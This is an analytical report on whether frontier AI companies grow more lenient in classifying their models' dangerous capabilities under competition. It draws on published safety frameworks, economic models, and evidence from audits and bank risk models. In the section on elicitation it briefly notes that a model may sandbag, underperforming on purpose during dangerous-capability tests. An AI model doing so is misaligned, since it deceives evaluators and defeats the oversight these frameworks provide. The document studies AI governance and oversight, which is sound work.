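# Do AI companies classify their own models' dangers more leniently over time?

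## What do AI companies classify, and what follows from a classification?

The companies that build the most capable AI models also judge how dangerous those models are. Most of the leading ones do so under a safety framework, a published policy that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections the company will add once a model has them. These policies deal with very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, covers events that could kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If a company decides that its model has reached a dangerous level of ability, it must add stronger protections; otherwise, it can sell the model without them. The same company trains the model, writes the rules, runs the tests and decides whether the model is dangerous, which raises the question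 of whether these decisions and rules become more lenient as companies compete.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first one that September. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its own policy on 17 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit of governments and companies in Seoul that same month, agreeing to adopt such policies, and four more signed later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. Anthropic (2026) still calls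 its policy a "voluntary framework", although laws in California and the European Union now refer to such documents.

Three dangers recur across the twelve frameworks: a model that helps people make biological weapons, one that automates or improves cyberattacks, and one that speeds up AI research itself. Nine of the frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are descriptions of a level of ability that should trigger stronger safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain the underlying logic. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a matching level, and the company should be able to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the company can't provide that protection, it should pause. Few frameworks come close to this ideal on paper. Stelling and colleagues, most of them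 at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. They acknowledge that this standard is demanding for such a young field, and the scores measure written commitments rather than conduct.

### The names of the levels

| Company | Label | What the label marks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until version 3 (February 2026) | AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on) | A package of safeguards, stricter as the number rises | The company puts the package in place, or pauses |
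| OpenAI | High | Ability that significantly widens an existing route to severe harm | Safeguards before release, and tighter security |
| OpenAI | Critical | Ability that opens a new route to severe harm | Safeguards already during development |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | The minimum abilities a model needs to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path | Safeguards, and a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable |

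Anthropic's labels differ in kind from the other two companies'. "High" describes what a model can do, while "ASL-3" came to describe the protections around it, with separate capability thresholds to determine which set of protections a model needed. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the ASL names only for protections the company already runs. For future abilities, it describes the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make. Google DeepMind added a lower tier in April 2026, the Tracked Capability Level, for risks that are significant but less than severe.

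The companies' thresholds overlap but differ. Anthropic's first biological threshold applies to a model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's High threshold in the same field applies to a model that can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. A model could cross one threshold and not the other, so comparing labels between companies is weak evidence of which company is stricter.

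### One model's path to release

OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains the most explicit account of how a classification happens. (In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would develop the framework further.) Suppose OpenAI has trained a new model, Heron, and wants to sell access to it.

The first step is to decide whether the framework covers Heron. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. A new top-of-the-line model always counts. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, decides doubtful cases. It also approves the threat models, which describe how harm could occur and from which the company derives its thresholds.

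Staff then run automated tests. For biological weapons, these include questions on five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, and on practical matters such as troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI wants the tests to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so the testers use a version of Heron that almost never refuses, on the highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the dangerous level.

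A score is only a proxy, because the test measures how well Heron answers questions, while the threshold concerns what a novice could achieve with Heron's help. Staff compile the scores and any caveats into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. Suppose Heron scores a little above the line on two tests and below it on the rest. The group has no formula for deciding such a case, so it uses "holistic judgment", which can include doubts about the tests themselves. It can find that Heron has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to draw dangerous help out of the model.

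If the finding is High, Heron needs security controls against theft and protections against misuse before the public gets access. Staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could occur, matches each with a protection, and estimates the risk that remains. The group then judges whether the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more testing of the protections, or ask for better ones.

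OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

Anthropic's process is different but ends in a similar way. Internal experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each model, and adds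 a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds below each Critical Capability Level, so that an alert should come before a model could reach the level unnoticed between two assessments. An alert requires the company to examine how close the model is to the level and draw up a response plan, but does not by itself classify the model.

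### Where leniency can enter

A rule or decision is lenient if it is less strict than the earlier rule, or an independent assessor, would have been on the same evidence. This can happen at five points along Heron's path.

Every later step in a classification refers back to the wording of the threshold. Words like "meaningful" and "significantly" don't specify an amount, and even thresholds that sound concrete can be hard to apply. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Two honest people could watch the same research team for a month and disagree about whether the model had this effect. The thresholds also lack an outside standard that would fix their meaning. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining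 how much risk it will tolerate, and METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its survey that there is no consensus on what counts as an acceptable level of risk.

The test can be lenient even if no one changes the wording. Elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, takes time and skilled labour, and too little of it tends to make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may later do in real use, since users keep finding better techniques. Google DeepMind concedes that others may put far more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than it puts into assessing them, and concludes that its tests must err on the side of caution. A model may also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI's answer is to find a testing method that overcomes this, or else to assume a conservative upper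 bound.

The company then interprets the results. OpenAI's procedure is slightly lopsided. If the automated scores stay below their thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may close the matter with no further action, while scores above the thresholds open a discussion. At Google DeepMind, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it can set a new, presumably higher, alert threshold. A company can have good reasons to do this. A model may do very well on a written test and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory, in which case the old threshold was based on the wrong measure. But a company that simply wanted to avoid the classification would do the same and give the same reason. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

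A strict classification can still have mild consequences, because companies also use judgment in choosing the safeguards attached to it. OpenAI presents its lists of protections against misuse as examples rather than a checklist. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each threshold but can accept a lower one that it considers adequate. Some frameworks also have competitor clauses, which let a company relax safeguards or count a risk as small because of what rivals do. Anthropic now separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace scarce experts in the development of new biological weapons, it recommends protection that would defeat even well-resourced attackers. At that threshold, Anthropic itself commits to extending protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures to more kinds of use, and to working with policymakers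 on early detection. The company explains that it cannot hold to the industry-wide standard alone.

Last, a company can leave a model out of the process. Repeating every test for each minor update would be impractical, so each framework limits which models it covers. At OpenAI, a smaller or adjusted version of a model that fell below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version only if it has gained materially in ability and the gain could undermine the earlier case for release. It compares the new version with the last one that was fully assessed, which is a sensible precaution because small gains across several versions are then counted together. Anthropic must include a model that it uses only internally if it has determined that the model's risks significantly exceed those it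 has already reported. In each case, the company judges the model's ability before fully assessing it.

### Lenient rules, lenient decisions and drift

A company can become more lenient by loosening its rule or by applying the same rule more leniently. The Heron example can show both, with invented numbers. Last year OpenAI set the threshold for High on its main biological test at 60 points, and classified an earlier model that scored 62 as High. Heron scores 70. If OpenAI has since raised the threshold to 75, Heron is not classified as High because the rule is more lenient. If the threshold is still 60 but the Safety Advisory Group concludes that the test no longer reflects real-world danger, Heron avoids the classification because the decision is more lenient. In both cases, Heron goes on sale without the High safeguards. Either change may be right, if the old threshold was too low or the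 test really has stopped being informative.

The difference between changing a rule and applying it leniently matters mostly because outsiders can detect a changed rule more easily. Anyone can compare two versions of a published framework and see that a sentence has changed. A lenient decision leaves the text as it was, so to detect one an outsider needs the test results, some idea of how hard the testers tried, and the reasoning that led from the scores to the classification. Comparing versions would not catch every rule change either, since OpenAI's framework does not include the scores that serve as indicative thresholds.

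The precision of a company's rules also affects where leniency is likely to appear. A company with exact thresholds and listed safeguards has to rewrite them publicly to become more lenient. When a company's rules instead call for "a strong argument", its idea of a strong argument can change for years without any change to the text, and outsiders see less of how the company decides. Anthropic acknowledges that under its more flexible approach, one developer's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Flexible wording isn't lenient in itself, and it can produce stricter results than a crude test would.

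Drift is a series of changes or decisions over time, most of them toward leniency. A single lenient decision is not drift, and neither is a framework that was weak from the start and hasn't changed. Counting classifications won't reveal drift, because models improve every year, and a company that applied a fixed threshold with constant strictness would place more of them above it over time. The number of models classified as High or Critical can therefore rise even when there is drift, if an unchanged standard would have put those models in these categories sooner or included others as well.

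## Why would competition push classifications down?

Classifying a model as dangerous burdens a company almost immediately. It has to build safeguards, it may have to delay the release, and some customers will go to a rival in the meantime. If it wrongly leaves the model unclassified, it may suffer no consequences, since the harm may not happen and would fall mostly on other people if it did. Competition can make this imbalance worse, as a simple model of the decision shows.

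### The cost of declaring

Suppose a company is unsure whether its AI model is over a threshold, and let p be the probability that it is. L is the harm from a missed call: the extra harm to expect if the model really is over the threshold and goes on sale without the stronger safeguards. The company bears only a share of that harm, s, through lawsuits or lost trust, for example. C is what it costs the company to declare the threshold reached. A company that considers only its own interests makes the declaration if

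p × s × L > C

If L = 20 and s = 0.5, in any unit of money, the company stands to lose 10 from a missed call. If declaring costs 2 (C = 2), it declares whenever p is above 0.2. Suppose a rival then releases a comparable product, so each month of delay loses more customers and C rises to 4. The break-even probability doubles to 0.4. With the same evidence about its model, a company that sees a 30% chance of being over the threshold would have declared before but does not now.

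A higher C usually delays a declaration rather than preventing it, because models keep improving. If p starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 with each new model, a company with C = 2 declares at its third model and a company with C = 4 at its fifth. The second company therefore sells its third and fourth models without the safeguards they would have had at C = 2.

If competition is equally fierce every year, the formula predicts constant leniency. Decisions become more lenient over time only if C rises (or s or L falls), and there are two reasons to expect C to rise. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to these policies, argues that the pressure grows with the commercial stakes. Higher thresholds also tend to require more expensive safeguards, so a company faces higher costs as its models reach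 them.

The same formula also predicts that a company will declare more often if it makes the consequences of a declaration lighter. If C falls from 2 to 1, the break-even probability falls to 0.1. A burst of new declarations could therefore follow when a company loosens its rules, and some of the strict calls discussed later in the report allow a rough test of this.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several formal economic models of the AI race. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. When the risk is low the firms race forever, and when it is high they don't race at all, but hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back together. In a behavioural experiment,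 *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The participants were developing a technology, not classifying its dangers, but the result suggests that C affects companies most when they are behind.

Evidence from inside a real company is scarcer. In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, published an account of how the old version had worked. Because Anthropic had promised to pause, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, with little visible benefit to the public. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities,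 and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he wished it were not in that position. GovAI lists this perverse incentive among Anthropic's reasons for the new version, which dropped the promise to pause.

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and the pressure was one of his arguments for it, so he had a reason to stress that pressure. But an employee gains little by casting doubt on his own company's risk assessments. His account is good evidence that people who worked on these decisions felt pressure not to declare, but much weaker evidence about whether that pressure altered any decision, in either direction.

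His account also fits the idea that leniency depends on the threshold. He thought the policy had worked fairly well when it required something difficult but achievable, such as making it hard for users to trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons. The pressure he described came from the next levels up, where he saw no plausible way to build the required protections in time without stopping or drastically slowing development.

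### What a rival's model changes

Competition can also lower L. If a rival already sells a model that gives the same dangerous help with weaker protections, a missed call adds less harm. If L falls from 20 to 10 and C stays at 2, the break-even probability is again 0.4.

Some companies have written this reasoning into their frameworks as competitor clauses, although these usually loosen the safeguards rather than the classification. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' frameworks explicitly or implicitly allowed for this: Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's. Under OpenAI's clause, which is among the more detailed, the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, provided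 that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is over the threshold, that its protections are weaker, and that matching them would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably, because companies struggle to measure their own models and know less about their rivals'. A rival may exaggerate its model's abilities in a press release or keep quiet about some of its protections, and either would make the clause seem more applicable than it is. Even if the comparison is accurate, the total risk may rise, because some harms grow with the number of users and a malicious user may combine two models with slightly different strengths.

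Standards could then fall in small steps. Suppose every company considers a 5% increase in total risk too small to matter, and compares each new model with the market at the time. Ten such increases in a row would raise total risk by 63%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A company can compare its model with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or with the most dangerous models already available. Under the second comparison, each model may look safe enough while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The paper found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used.

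The fall could also be sudden if one careless release lets several companies invoke their clauses at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far it can follow, but the least careful company still determines how low the others may go. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

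Defenders of these clauses reply that fixed standards penalise careful companies. If one company keeps expensive protections while a rival sells an equally capable model without them, anyone who wants to make a weapon will use the rival's model. The careful company loses money, and the public gains almost nothing. If this goes on long enough, the company falls behind and can do less safety research. Anthropic has made a similar argument, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

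This is a serious argument, and GovAI accepts that the collective action problem behind it is real. But GovAI points out that a company with an escape clause has an incentive to argue that its added risk is small even when it isn't. Every company can also make this argument at the same time, each believing that it is the careful one. The argument is a better reason to want common rules than to let a company with money at stake decide, on poor information about its rivals, when it may relax its own rules.

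### Leniency without calculation

Decisions could become lenient even if nobody at the company weighs public harm against profit in the way the formula suggests, because p is an estimate, and people's estimates tend to favor the side they work for.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms to judge the same five invented cases, in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were to imagine that the company had hired them to audit its accounts, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering putting money into it. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%, even though no real client would see their answers.

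In a second experiment, members of the public acted as buyers and sellers of a fictional firm, or as agents who advised them. Afterwards the agents gave the experimenter a private valuation, with a bonus if it came close to an expert panel's. The experts had valued the firm at $14 million. Sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuation by about $0.1 million, but they were about $4.2 million below the experts. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', and only 25% were right.

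These results bear on Karnofsky's view that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls. People with a conflict of interest are poor judges of how it affects them, so an insider's confidence doesn't prove that the calls were reasonable. The experiments can't show that he was wrong about any particular decision, however. AI companies' staff also have a closer tie to the product than an outside auditor has to a client.

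The experiments fit less well with the idea that competition causes the bias. Moore and colleagues paid some agents a flat fee, some according to the sale price, and some partly through future business that the client could award. Working for one side was enough to bias the agents' private valuations, and the type of payment made no significant difference. The sums were only a few dollars, so this is weak evidence about the effect of billions, and the gap of eight percentage points among the auditors comes from hypothetical cases chosen for their ambiguity. Still, if AI companies are similar, their staff would be somewhat lenient even without strong rivals, and would be about as lenient in one year as in the next.

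Leniency could also accumulate through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. She studied why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 despite known problems with the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at liftoff. Vaughan expected to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules, but she learned from the records that NASA had followed its procedures and gradually come to regard the O-ring damage as an acceptable risk.

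Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how NASA came to discount the warning signs. Some were mixed. A flight with damaged O-rings was followed by one with less damage or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Others looked like freak events that were unlikely to recur. Eventually damage occurred so often that it seemed a normal part of how the shuttle worked. NASA held a formal, adversarial review before each launch, but the reviewers relied on the project engineers for their evidence, so they tended to confirm the previous judgment, and each review became a basis for the next. Because of schedule pressure, NASA would not take time to investigate an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating, though it always stopped flights for a clear danger such as a cracked fuel duct.

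*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are in a similar position. Each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. But a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety when catastrophes are rare. Suppose a company thinks there is a 40% chance that its model is over a threshold, and that a model over the threshold would have a 5% chance of contributing to a catastrophe in a year. After a year without one, the company should lower its estimate only to about 39%. If it treats that year as proof of safety, it will be too lenient with the next model, and it may repeat the mistake the year after.

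Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented disasters, and acknowledge that such cases show how normalization works but not how often it ends in failure. An organisation that relaxed an unnecessary precaution and never had an accident wouldn't appear in the sample. Engineers sometimes learn that a warning sign is harmless, and from inside the organisation that can look just like normalization.

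Credit ratings offer a more direct test of how competition affects assessors. Companies that borrow money pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay it. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this difference to compare how the two older agencies behaved under more and less competition.

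Where Fitch had a larger share, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less informative. When competition was low, firms that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as sound, but only 2.2 times as likely when competition was high. The effect on ratings was larger for firms with more debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating. Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that agencies invest in accuracy to protect their future profits, and have less reason to when competition shrinks those profits. Bond defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, so a lenient agency can go undetected for a long time. A company that underestimates a model's danger can also go undetected for a long time.

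Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. They used the same measure of competition but controlled differently for unobserved features of each industry, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Becker and Milbourn also cite research in which competition improved the work of stock analysts. Average ratings fell slightly over the period they studied, so even on their account ratings were more lenient only relative to those in less competitive industries. Rating agencies also differ from AI companies because they compete to sell their judgments to the firms they judge, whereas an AI company classifies its model as a step toward selling it. Becker and Milbourn's study makes it plausible that reputation protects accuracy less well under competition, but it is too contested to be strong evidence on its own.

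### What pushes the other way

Reputation can also make companies stricter. Williams and colleagues note that a company known for safety may attract customers, partners and talented staff, be better prepared for future regulation, and suffer less reputational damage if something goes wrong. In the formula, these benefits raise s or lower C. Competition can strengthen them when buyers care about safety and can tell which company is more careful. A buyer may notice a leaked password or an offensive answer fairly quickly, but has almost no way to check a company's claim that its model could not help someone build a biological weapon. Reputation should therefore do more to prevent everyday failures than the rare catastrophes that these thresholds cover.

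Liability would raise s more directly, by making the company pay for harm to others, but at present it does little. Gallagher notes that the largest penalty under California's law on AI safety frameworks is $1 million per violation, when OpenAI was valued at $730 billion. Even under a much stricter law, a company couldn't pay more than it owns, and the harms in question could exceed that.

Employees can make it harder for a company to classify its models leniently. Karnofsky recalled that when colleagues at Anthropic considered changing a safeguard, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. A company with no such staff or reports doesn't face this pressure, so its strength must vary a good deal between companies. Staff can also lose the argument. Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left several leading companies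 and said publicly that products had taken priority over safety.

Finally, declaring a model dangerous can be good publicity. A company that announces that its model could help with advanced cyberattacks also shows customers and investors how capable the model is. If declaring costs 2 in safeguards and delay but brings publicity worth 1, the net cost is 1 and the break-even probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If the publicity is worth more than the safeguards and delay cost, the company gains by declaring regardless of the evidence. This incentive should be strongest at thresholds where the safeguards are cheap or already in place, and weakest where a declaration would stop the company from selling the model.

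## How can leniency be told apart from honest revision?

An incentive to be lenient doesn't prove that a company acted on it. Companies wrote their first frameworks in 2023 and 2024, when almost nobody had experience measuring dangerous abilities, so the frameworks were likely to need correcting. Some corrections will loosen a rule, and some of those changes will be justified.

### Honest reasons for a weaker rule or a late call

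A company may have set its early thresholds badly. Suppose it decided in 2023 to classify a model as dangerous once the model answered 80% of a set of virology questions correctly. By 2025 its models score 90%, but a laboratory study finds that beginners who use them do no better than beginners with a textbook. If the company raises the threshold, its rule becomes both more lenient and more accurate. But if the company was guessing in 2023, it should also find that some thresholds were too lenient, unless it deliberately guessed on the cautious side.

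Classifications can also change because tests improve. A company may classify a model late because only a new test revealed what the model could do. It may also drop a classification because the old test measured the wrong thing. In that case, it should be able to publish both results and explain why it trusts the newer one. Better elicitation, however, should usually make classifications stricter.

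Better safeguards may make some older protections unnecessary. They can justify releasing a dangerous model, but not classifying it as less dangerous, because a capability threshold describes what the model can do without its protections.

Finally, a company may change only its public wording. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could strengthen its internal process while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse. If a company deletes a promise to use external testers, for example, outsiders may be able to tell from its next few system cards whether it still uses them. Even if it does, the company can now stop without breaking a promise.

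None of these explanations depends on how much a strict decision would cost the company. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, uses this to separate honest error from strategy in banks, which often estimate the risk of their own loans for regulators. Stronger demand for loans or tighter capital rules should lead more banks to choose optimistic risk models if they are choosing strategically, but should have no effect on their choice if poor estimates are honest mistakes.

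An AI company's honest errors should likewise be no more common at thresholds that are burdensome to declare than at others, and no more common just after a rival's release. Errors that followed the incentives wouldn't prove that anyone lied, however. The auditors and agents whom Moore and colleagues studied favoured the side they worked for without realising how much.

### The same model, judged by the company and by an outsider

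The most direct test is to have an assessor with no stake in the product judge the same model. If the assessor places it over the threshold and the company doesn't, the company has been lenient in the assessor's judgment.

A single disagreement is weak evidence of bias, because competent assessors often disagree. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared the default risks that nine large American banks assigned to the same loans. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically above or below the median. An outside AI evaluator may also have had less time with the model than the company's own staff, or have its own reasons to warn of danger. Showing bias requires disagreements that consistently go in one direction, preferably by a wider margin when the company has more to gain. Showing drift also requires the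 gap to grow over time.

Researchers have shown bias of this kind in banking. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Under the international Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could use its own models, once the supervisor had approved them, to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. Like an AI company, the bank assessed a risk itself and was worse off if it found the risk to be high.

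Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used a delay in the German reform to compare banks' risk estimates. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years the 45 banks that chose to use them had some loans whose estimates determined their capital and others whose estimates didn't yet count. Some firms had borrowed from two of these banks, and the estimate counted at only one. Both banks were estimating the firm's chance of defaulting in the next year, but for the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower at the bank where it counted.

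The researchers could also compare the estimates with actual defaults. From 2008 to 2012, the banks put the average risk of default at 1.8% for loans where the estimate determined capital requirements and 2.6% for the others. In each of those years, the supposedly safer loans defaulted more often. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

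Honest error explains this poorly. The recession is unlikely to have caused the gap, because it affected both kinds of loan and the gap persisted in the recovery. Inexperience should have produced the opposite result, because supervisors approved the better models first, and those models were better at predicting which borrowers would default. The bias also matched the banks' incentives, since banks that were shorter of capital reported lower risk for the same firm. Banks charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, so they seem to have known about the risk.

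Part of the bias could have an innocent cause. If three banks put a firm's risk of default at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the truth is 2%, the most optimistic bank offers the cheapest loan and wins the customer. The supervisor's records then contain only the 1%, which understates the risk even though nobody has cheated. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this, although the interest rates suggest it isn't the whole explanation. They also found that banks' estimates for existing borrowers stayed about the same when the reform made those figures count. The bias came mainly from loans made after the reform, for which a supervisor had no earlier figure to compare. If AI companies behave similarly, leniency will be easier to find in the first classification of a new kind of danger than in the reversal of an earlier classification.

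Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found evidence of bias without waiting for loans to default. In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. They took estimates from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013 and compared each with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

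Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, tended to report less risk, which suggests that incentives influenced the estimates. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with a risk estimate 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, estimates differed between banks by as much as one percentage point, when the median estimate in the sample was only 0.7%.

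Plosser and Santos then considered other explanations. If banks were learning from losses, a bank that had just lost money would have less capital and would raise its risk estimates, but they found that banks with less capital gave lower estimates. Lack of skill should make a bank's estimates too high in some cases and too low in others. A bank more willing to take risks might both hold little capital and see little danger, so they compared each bank with itself over time, and the link between low capital and low estimates remained. The link was also stronger for private borrowers, about which there is less public information and a bank has more room for judgment.

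In the German study, banks underreported risk most for the safest firms, while in the American study the effect of low capital was greatest for risky borrowers. Both papers explain their result by the same feature of the capital formula. A small cut in a low risk estimate saves a lot of capital, so a bank gains most from understating the risk of its safest loans. But a risky loan needs a bigger cut to save the same amount, so a bank might understate the risk of those loans more. Part of the difference may come from the units, since Behn and colleagues used percentages for this test and Plosser and Santos used percentage points. Still, if the same theory can explain both results, neither is a test of it. Researchers who look for leniency in AI companies should therefore say beforehand where they expect to find it.

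No comparable data exist for AI. Plosser and Santos had almost 15,000 loans, while each leading AI company releases a handful of major models a year. Normally only the company that made a model issues a determination on it, though METR and other outsiders test some of the same models, which allows comparisons in individual cases. AI also has no equivalent of the default rate, because catastrophes are too rare to check estimates against. Colliard describes the same difficulty for banks whose models differ only in how they treat extreme losses. The regulator learns that a model was too optimistic once the losses arrive, when the bank has already failed and can't be punished.

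### The same evidence under old and new wording

Anyone can apply the old and new versions of a framework to a model's published test results. If the old version would have required stronger safeguards than the new one does, the rule has become more lenient. Only the wording can account for the difference, because the test results are the same.

Leniency is easiest to tell apart from honest revision when both versions of a framework contain numbers. Stelling and colleagues note that the draft framework from xAI, the company behind the Grok models, contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained the capability thresholds. The draft wasn't binding, and the sequence of events doesn't show why xAI removed them. But the deletion made a difference to a real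 model, which many changes of wording never do.

When a company replaces a number with a phrase such as "meaningful assistance", comparing the old and new rules depends on how the reader interprets the phrase. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving several people the same results and both texts, without telling them which text is newer, and counting how often they reach a stricter answer under each. Outsiders are better placed to run this test than the other four, since frameworks and many test results are public. It can show that a rule became more lenient, but explaining the change requires other evidence.

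### The share of revisions that weaken a rule

If companies were only correcting errors, and the errors were equally likely to be too strict or too lenient, then about half of their revisions should weaken a rule. Suppose a researcher goes through a company's framework and finds 12 substantial revisions, 10 of which weaken it. Treat each revision as the toss of a fair coin. There are 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses. Of these, 66 have exactly ten heads, 12 have eleven and 1 has twelve, which makes 79 in all. The chance of at least 10 weakening revisions is therefore

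79 / 4,096 ≈ 1.9%

By the usual standards of statistics this would count as good evidence against equal odds. It proves much less than it seems to.

Revisions aren't independent the way coin tosses are, because a company usually rewrites its framework all at once, with one team and one philosophy behind every change. If the 10 weakening revisions came from two rewrites and the 2 strengthening ones from a third, there would be only three independent events, two of which weakened the rules. A fair coin gives at least two heads in three tosses half the time.

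The researcher also has to decide what counts as weaker. *Silent Revision* (2026) codes changes to AI companies' frameworks in this way. It treats a change from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary" as a weakening, and a renumbering of levels with the same force and scope as immaterial. The first judgment is reasonable, but another reader could argue that a company which updates its safety case as often as before has changed nothing. If a second coder decided that two of the 10 revisions counted as weaker had strengthened the rules, the count would fall to 8 of 12. If weakening and strengthening were equally likely, a count at least that high would occur 19% of the time. A count also gives the deletion of a promise to pause the same weight as a softened verb.

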